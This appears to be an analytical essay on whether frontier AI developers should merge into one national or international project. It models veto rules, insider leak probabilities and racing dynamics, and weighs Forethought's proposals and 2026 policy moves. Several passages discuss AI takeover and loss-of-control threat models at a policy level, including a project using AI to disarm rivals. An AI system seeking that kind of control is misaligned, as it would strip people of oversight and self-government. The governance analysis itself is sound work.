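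A weaker partner's veto may last only as long as the stronger partner needs its help. Britain never used its veto over the bomb to block anything, but American senators were alarmed to learn of it. A new arrangement removed it in January 1948. In December 1950 Harry Truman promised Clement Attlee, the British Prime Minister, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it better, according to the American diplomat Philip Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. American officials later argued that the British should delete the promise from their minutes.

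Forethought's proposed international project is meant as a compromise. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The other members would have at most 48% of the votes between them, so no major decision could pass without the United States.

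The model shows what these rules do. Suppose the nine founders are equally accurate judges with independent errors, and no other countries have joined yet:

| Who must approve | Takes the bad step (V* = −1) | Misses the good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Any six of the nine | 0.1% | 4% |
| Six of the nine, including the United States | 0.06% | 18% |
| All nine | Almost never | 79% |

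Requiring six approvals already makes bad steps very rare. Adding an American veto makes them only slightly rarer, but the project then misses more than four times as many good steps. Since such a veto does little for safety in this example, it is presumably a condition of American membership.

Forethought would also give every founder access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the founders used them whenever they disagreed with a step, the last row of the table would apply. They probably wouldn't, since shutting down a shared project is expensive, but a founder could threaten to do it. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and mentions an alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. A worried country could then withdraw its support without stopping everyone else.

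Vetoes inside the organisation have the same effect. If security officers, lawyers, safety researchers and two government departments can each block a step, the project will block a good step 58% of the time, as in the earlier example of five agents with vetoes. The blocked step might be a safety measure, such as a pause or a warning to the public. Requiring several approvals before a project releases weights makes sense because release is permanent, but if a pause needed as many approvals, the most optimistic manager could prevent it. One solution is to let any senior safety official stop work for a few days, after which a vote decides whether work resumes.

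### What the remedies cost

A two-person rule, under which nobody can copy the weights alone, makes theft much less likely. With 2,000 staff and a 1 in 10,000 chance that each is willing to leak, the chance that at least one is willing is 18%, while the chance that at least two are is 1.8%. Those two would also have to find each other without getting caught. At the higher rate from Los Alamos, the chances are 55% and 19%. Such rules protect ideas much less well than files. Hall described the bomb's design principle on a sheet of paper, which a two-person rule could not have prevented.

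Dividing a project into compartments, so that people know only what their own work requires, does more to protect ideas. Seborer was an Army technician who worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. Carr (2020), in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, finds that Seborer had only a limited view of the project, contrary to a newspaper's claim that he probably knew more than the other three spies. But Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the plutonium bomb because he played a major part in developing it. Compartments therefore limited what an average spy could give away, but offered little protection against those with the most valuable knowledge.

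Compartments also reduce one of the main benefits of merging, which is that researchers can examine all the evidence together. If an alignment researcher can't see how a model was trained, the project has given up some accuracy for secrecy. Compartments can help a dishonest leader too, because employees who each see a small part of a plan may not recognise it.

Limits on executives address that danger directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent even their most privileged staff, including the chief executive, from getting around rules on how they use internal models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't. Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and one other officer usually make the final decision on whether a risk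 assessment is adequate. Such limits would be harder to maintain in a single project because, as Forethought notes, its checks and balances would be a matter of policy, and no competitors could punish it for dropping them.

Protected dissent gives employees an alternative to keeping quiet or leaking. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be about 2%. If each had even a 2% chance of noticing a serious flaw and speaking up, the chance that someone would do so would be about 98%. Sharing risk reports widely therefore seems well worth the risk of a leak. The same argument doesn't apply to model weights, because employees don't need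 to copy them in order to object.

A reporting channel prevents leaks only if somebody with power responds. During the Second World War, the physicists Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard took their concerns about the bomb to the American government and failed to persuade it. A young scientist who shared their fears could reasonably have concluded that official channels were useless. Daniel Ellsberg also went to senators before he leaked the Pentagon Papers to the press.

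### Steps that take an organisation

Whether a merger removes unilateral action or moves it inside the merged project depends mainly on what the dangerous step requires. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large team, which no single employee has. Merging all eight developers would therefore reduce the number able to start a dangerous training run from eight to one, as long as the partners stayed together and nobody else caught up. The remaining risk would lie with the project's head, and no rival would be in a position to choose differently if the head made a mistake.

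Anyone with access to weights or a method can leak them. Before a merger, eight sets of managers can decide to publish, and any of their employees can leak. The merger leaves one set of managers but keeps the employees, some of whom may now have Hall's motive. If all 2,000 of them had access to the weights, a leak would be about as likely as a lone decision-maker taking a bad step. Limiting access to 200 would lower the chance of a leak to 2%, but separate developers could also limit access, without first putting all their secrets in one place.

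## The argument for consolidation, premise by premise

A merger does most to prevent dangerous steps that take a whole organisation, such as training a frontier model. The argument that developers should therefore merge needs five premises:

1. The least careful developer largely sets the risk for everyone.
2. Merging reduces the number of independent actors.
3. The developers that matter would join.
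4. The merged project would be careful enough.
5. The costs of merging would not outweigh the gain in safety.

Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 33% confident that all five are true. That figure is somewhat too low because the premises aren't quite independent. A government competent enough to run a careful project would probably also be better at getting developers to join it. Most of the premises are partly true.

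### Whether the least careful developer sets the risk

This premise holds best for misuse of open-weight models and fails for everyday harms such as bad medical advice. For loss of control, its truth depends on whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one.

Amodei is fairly hopeful about containment. He thinks carefully built AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, a careful developer also lowers the risk from its rivals. This is plausible for hacking, where a careful developer's model could find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than repairing software.

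### Whether merging leaves fewer actors

Merging reduces the number of organisations able to train a frontier model, but not the number of employees who could leak one. Forethought adds that teams inside a merged project might still race one another.

The project also has to keep new competitors out. Forethought points out that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still make a profit. For example, if total revenue is 300 and training costs 100, two projects would each receive 150 in revenue and make a profit of 50, and a third could enter and break even. A merger therefore needs either a ban on outside training or control over something that outsiders need.

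*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for control through a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies that would have first claim on the most advanced chips. Private frontier training would remain legal, but companies outside the partnership would mostly build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. The paper predicts that this would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It says this would concentrate power further, but that the rising cost of training is already concentrating it.

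Forethought's draft treaty for an international project relies on barring member countries from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approves. Such a limit weakens as training methods improve. If developers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the computation, after two years a model trained just under the limit would match one that needs about 9 × 10²⁷ operations today. The project could lower the threshold under Forethought's proposal, but each reduction would mean policing more computers.

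Even a successful monopoly may not last. Forethought bases its international project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. A merged AI project would probably face competition sooner, since its closest rivals today are months behind.

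### When only some developers join

Suppose the five American companies merge and the three Chinese ones stay out, which leaves four organisations instead of eight. In the unilateralist model, the chance that at least one of them takes a bad step (V* = −1) is

1 − 0.841⁴ = 50%

compared with 75% for eight organisations and 16% for one. The merger goes more than halfway from eight organisations to one, but achieves well under half of the possible reduction in risk. This is because each further merger is worth more than the one before. Going from eight organisations to seven lowers the chance by less than 5 percentage points, while going from two to one lowers it by 13. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the last few developers to join, who are presumably the hardest to persuade.

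The other mechanisms behave differently:

| Risk | Eight developers | One Western project and three outsiders | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes the bad step | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| At least one project goes wrong, at 5% each | 34% | 19% | 5% |
| The winner of a race causes a disaster | 89% | 80% | 0% |
| Misuse by attackers who can pick any model | Set by the weakest of eight | Set by the weakest of four | Set by the merged project |

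The race figures come from the harshest version of the model in *Racing to the precipice*, in which losing is as bad as a disaster. They also depend on the merged project being no more capable than its rivals. But combining five companies' chips would probably give it a larger lead, and so more room for precautions.

The 50% figure assumes that the outsiders are typical. If the three most optimistic companies stay out, the chance is still 75%, as with the partial promise considered earlier.

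A Western merger would also do little about open-weight models. Moonshot and Zhipu would be outside it and still free to publish their weights, so the merger would barely affect an attacker who already uses their models. If the Western project then paused development for a year as a precaution, open models would probably overtake it, since they are only months behind.

China might respond by merging its own developers. That would leave two projects and lower the chance of the bad step to 29%. But these national champions might fear losing more than private companies do. In the race model, two teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster face a 67% risk, the same as five teams that think losing is half as bad.

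Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American push could provoke it into starting. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. If they are right, a Western merger could create the rivalry its supporters want it to win. The risk would be smaller if the United States invited China to join, or at least made the project's purpose and limits easy to verify.

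### Whether the merged project would be careful

Whether a merged project would delay for safety depends heavily on why the government merged the developers. As Rendall and colleagues report, a US congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that the government create "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A long delay for safety would be hard to justify in a project with that purpose. Forethought similarly argues that if the United States centralised to beat China, a pause at the crucial moment might be politically harder, even if the merger had given the country a larger lead.

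The argument for consolidation also depends on who would be in charge. One reader of Forethought's note had been drafting a similar article, but gave up after concluding that the Trump administration would probably appoint someone who didn't take the dangers seriously. With separate developers, a bad appointment at one doesn't change how the others are run.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes what a careful project might look like. It would have its own auditors, and a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare detailed plans for emergencies, such as the theft of its model weights, an adversary's AGI or an attempt by insiders to seize power. These precautions are sensible, but separate developers could adopt nearly all of them too, so they aren't reasons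 to merge.

Another reader thought a merged project would be safer because it would probably slow AI progress massively. The reader argued that this was the most important effect of centralising and that Forethought had missed it. According to the reader, many nuclear fusion projects made rapid progress in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after supporters of one large, expensive type of reactor won most of the government funding. Someone else replied that fusion probably had to wait for better magnets and materials anyway.

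Forethought had counted bureaucracy as a drawback because the United States might lose its lead, but the reader saw it as an advantage because it would allow more time to solve alignment. One of Forethought's authors called this position reasonable but didn't favour a slowdown that also made people less competent at reducing the risks. A slowdown also helps much less if developers outside the merger carry on. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, a merger that delayed the West by four months would put a Chinese developer in front. The merger also might not slow development at all, since the project would have everyone's chips.

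### Forethought's case against centralising

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024, updated March 2025) compares one Western project with several in terms of racing, security and power.

Merging would end most racing between Western companies, but Forethought doubts that this benefit is as large as it seems. Governments could instead reduce racing through regulation, and competition can also drive a race to the top, for example by giving rivals a reason to examine one another's systems.

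How a merger would affect the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country with a large lead can slow down later and still stay ahead, so a merger that sped up American development might reduce racing. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the United States down, and China might speed up, try harder to steal model weights or even blockade Taiwan. Forethought can't say which effects would be larger.

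Forethought finds that consolidation would have mixed effects on security, for the reasons given earlier, but expects that several projects could be secure enough if the government provided or required strong protection.

Forethought's main objection to consolidation is that it would concentrate power. A merged project would control more resources than any single company does now, and no Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply. If AI becomes extremely capable, people without access to those systems could lose much of their influence over how society develops. The project and the government would probably also be less independent of each other, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

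Careful design could limit these effects. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. But Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring such limits once it became very powerful.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. The project's board would decide which principles the AI followed, and the project could then disarm rivals or prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could monitor it and take it over by force. A government project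 has no such authority over it, which is one reason Forethought would rather have several governments share control.

The 2024 note concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Forethought's best guess is that it would probably be bad overall, because of the concentration of power. It calls the note a rough one, and lists several ways in which it could be wrong:

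- Several projects might be impossible to protect from theft.
- Regulation might fail to stop Western companies from racing.
- China might be unable to speed up as much as the United States.
- Someone might design a single project with robust checks on its power.
- The risks from misaligned AI, or from the spread of catastrophic technologies, might outweigh the risks from concentrated power.

The last possibility probably explains most of the disagreement. Forethought's authors put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. Suppose that merging would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth, and that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, merging lowers it by 2 percentage points, so merging is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a dictatorship by less than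 2 points. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, that limit rises to 10 points.

A reader who thought takeover more likely than Forethought does also disagreed about how bad the outcomes are, preferring almost any human group in control to losing control to AI. If a dictatorship is half as bad as a takeover, the limits double to 4 and 20 points. Two people could therefore agree about a merger's effects and still disagree about whether it should happen. But the one-fifth cut in takeover risk is an assumption, and Forethought doubts that merging would reduce that risk significantly.

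Some supporters of a merger argue that it is inevitable, so people should start building a good version now. They expect rising costs, national security or one company's runaway lead to produce a single project. Forethought replies that higher costs would mean fewer projects, but not necessarily only one, and that governments can get what they need through contracts. To limit a runaway lead, a government could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would help preserve competition, but it would also give powerful weights to more developers, each of which might protect them badly.

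### Designs between one project and many

Forethought thinks that how well people run either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Three designs try to keep some of the benefits of each:

| Design | Differing judgments | Weakest safeguards | Repeated risks | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project trains, many companies sell | Addressed for training and publishing weights | Partly addressed, since sellers may differ | Addressed for base models | Addressed for training but not for sales |
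| International project | Addressed among members | Addressed only if outsiders comply | Addressed among members | Addressed among members |
| Several regulated developers | Addressed if a regulator must approve each step | Addressed by minimum standards | Addressed only by making each project safer | Addressed if limits bind everyone |

One of Forethought's authors proposed the first design in a reply to readers. A single project would train the base model, test it for catastrophic risks and do almost nothing else. More than five companies would then refine the model, build products and sell access. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and nobody in the West would race to train a larger model. The author admitted it was unclear whether anyone could limit the project's power in this way.

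The arrangement would also move the weakest link to the companies selling access, because attackers would go to whichever had the poorest safeguards. That might be easier to fix than today's weakest-link problem. If the project kept the weights on its own machines, it could cut off a careless seller, which nobody can do to a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the second design, the nine-founder project whose voting rules the previous section described. Compared with regulated private companies, the project would reduce racing and allow more time to deal with misalignment, but it would also concentrate power more and reduce innovation. Compared with a purely American project, it would make it harder for any one country to become a dictatorship through AI. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three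 or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would speed up AI at first, but Forethought would accept that to gain a lead big enough to let the project pause later.

Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to AI, promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the project's equity. Countries that refused would be unable to trade in AI-related products with members. The equity is a weak incentive for China. Forethought reserves 10% for cooperating countries, half divided equally and half by population. If every country cooperated, China would get about 0.9%. It could also join and buy part of a further 23%, but the United States would keep its majority. China would be giving up three frontier companies in return, so the threat to its trade would have to be its main reason to agree.

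The proposal leaves most of humanity with little say. Forethought defends this partly by arguing that going from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people is a much bigger gain than going from there to all 8 billion. The first step is bigger as a ratio, but the second would include billions of people whom the coalition leaves out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project instead. It predicts that a single project could spend more on safety without fear of a rival overtaking it, but warns that the project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member state.

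The 2026 proposal tentatively favours merging, whereas the 2024 note leaned against it. The two are compatible, because the earlier one concerned a Western project that the United States would probably dominate. Still, the later proposal's author has become more hesitant, because AI may improve itself less explosively than he had expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

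In 2026 the leading companies and the US government mostly favoured the third design, several developers under common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. Amodei's November essay added principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

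Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). A month later he was pressing for independent oversight of the most powerful models and had discussed it with the heads of other laboratories, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026).

Coordination among the companies has already begun. In September, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei wants the US government to mediate, or at least enable, such cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. An exemption could be limited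 to specific safety measures, with regulators present at the talks, so that companies couldn't use it to fix prices or keep out smaller rivals.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to go further, arguing that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes political control of AI and responds to arguments of this kind that people demand such control over every major new technology. In June there was also talk of the government buying stakes in the major AI companies (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Having a shared owner might reduce the companies' rivalry without merging them, but it would give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates.

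So far the administration has chosen something much weaker. In September, after meeting the heads of several AI companies, Donald Trump unveiled a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that he then named four officials to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority. The Force therefore can't compel a reluctant developer to accept evaluators or slow down, and it has even less power over developers in China.
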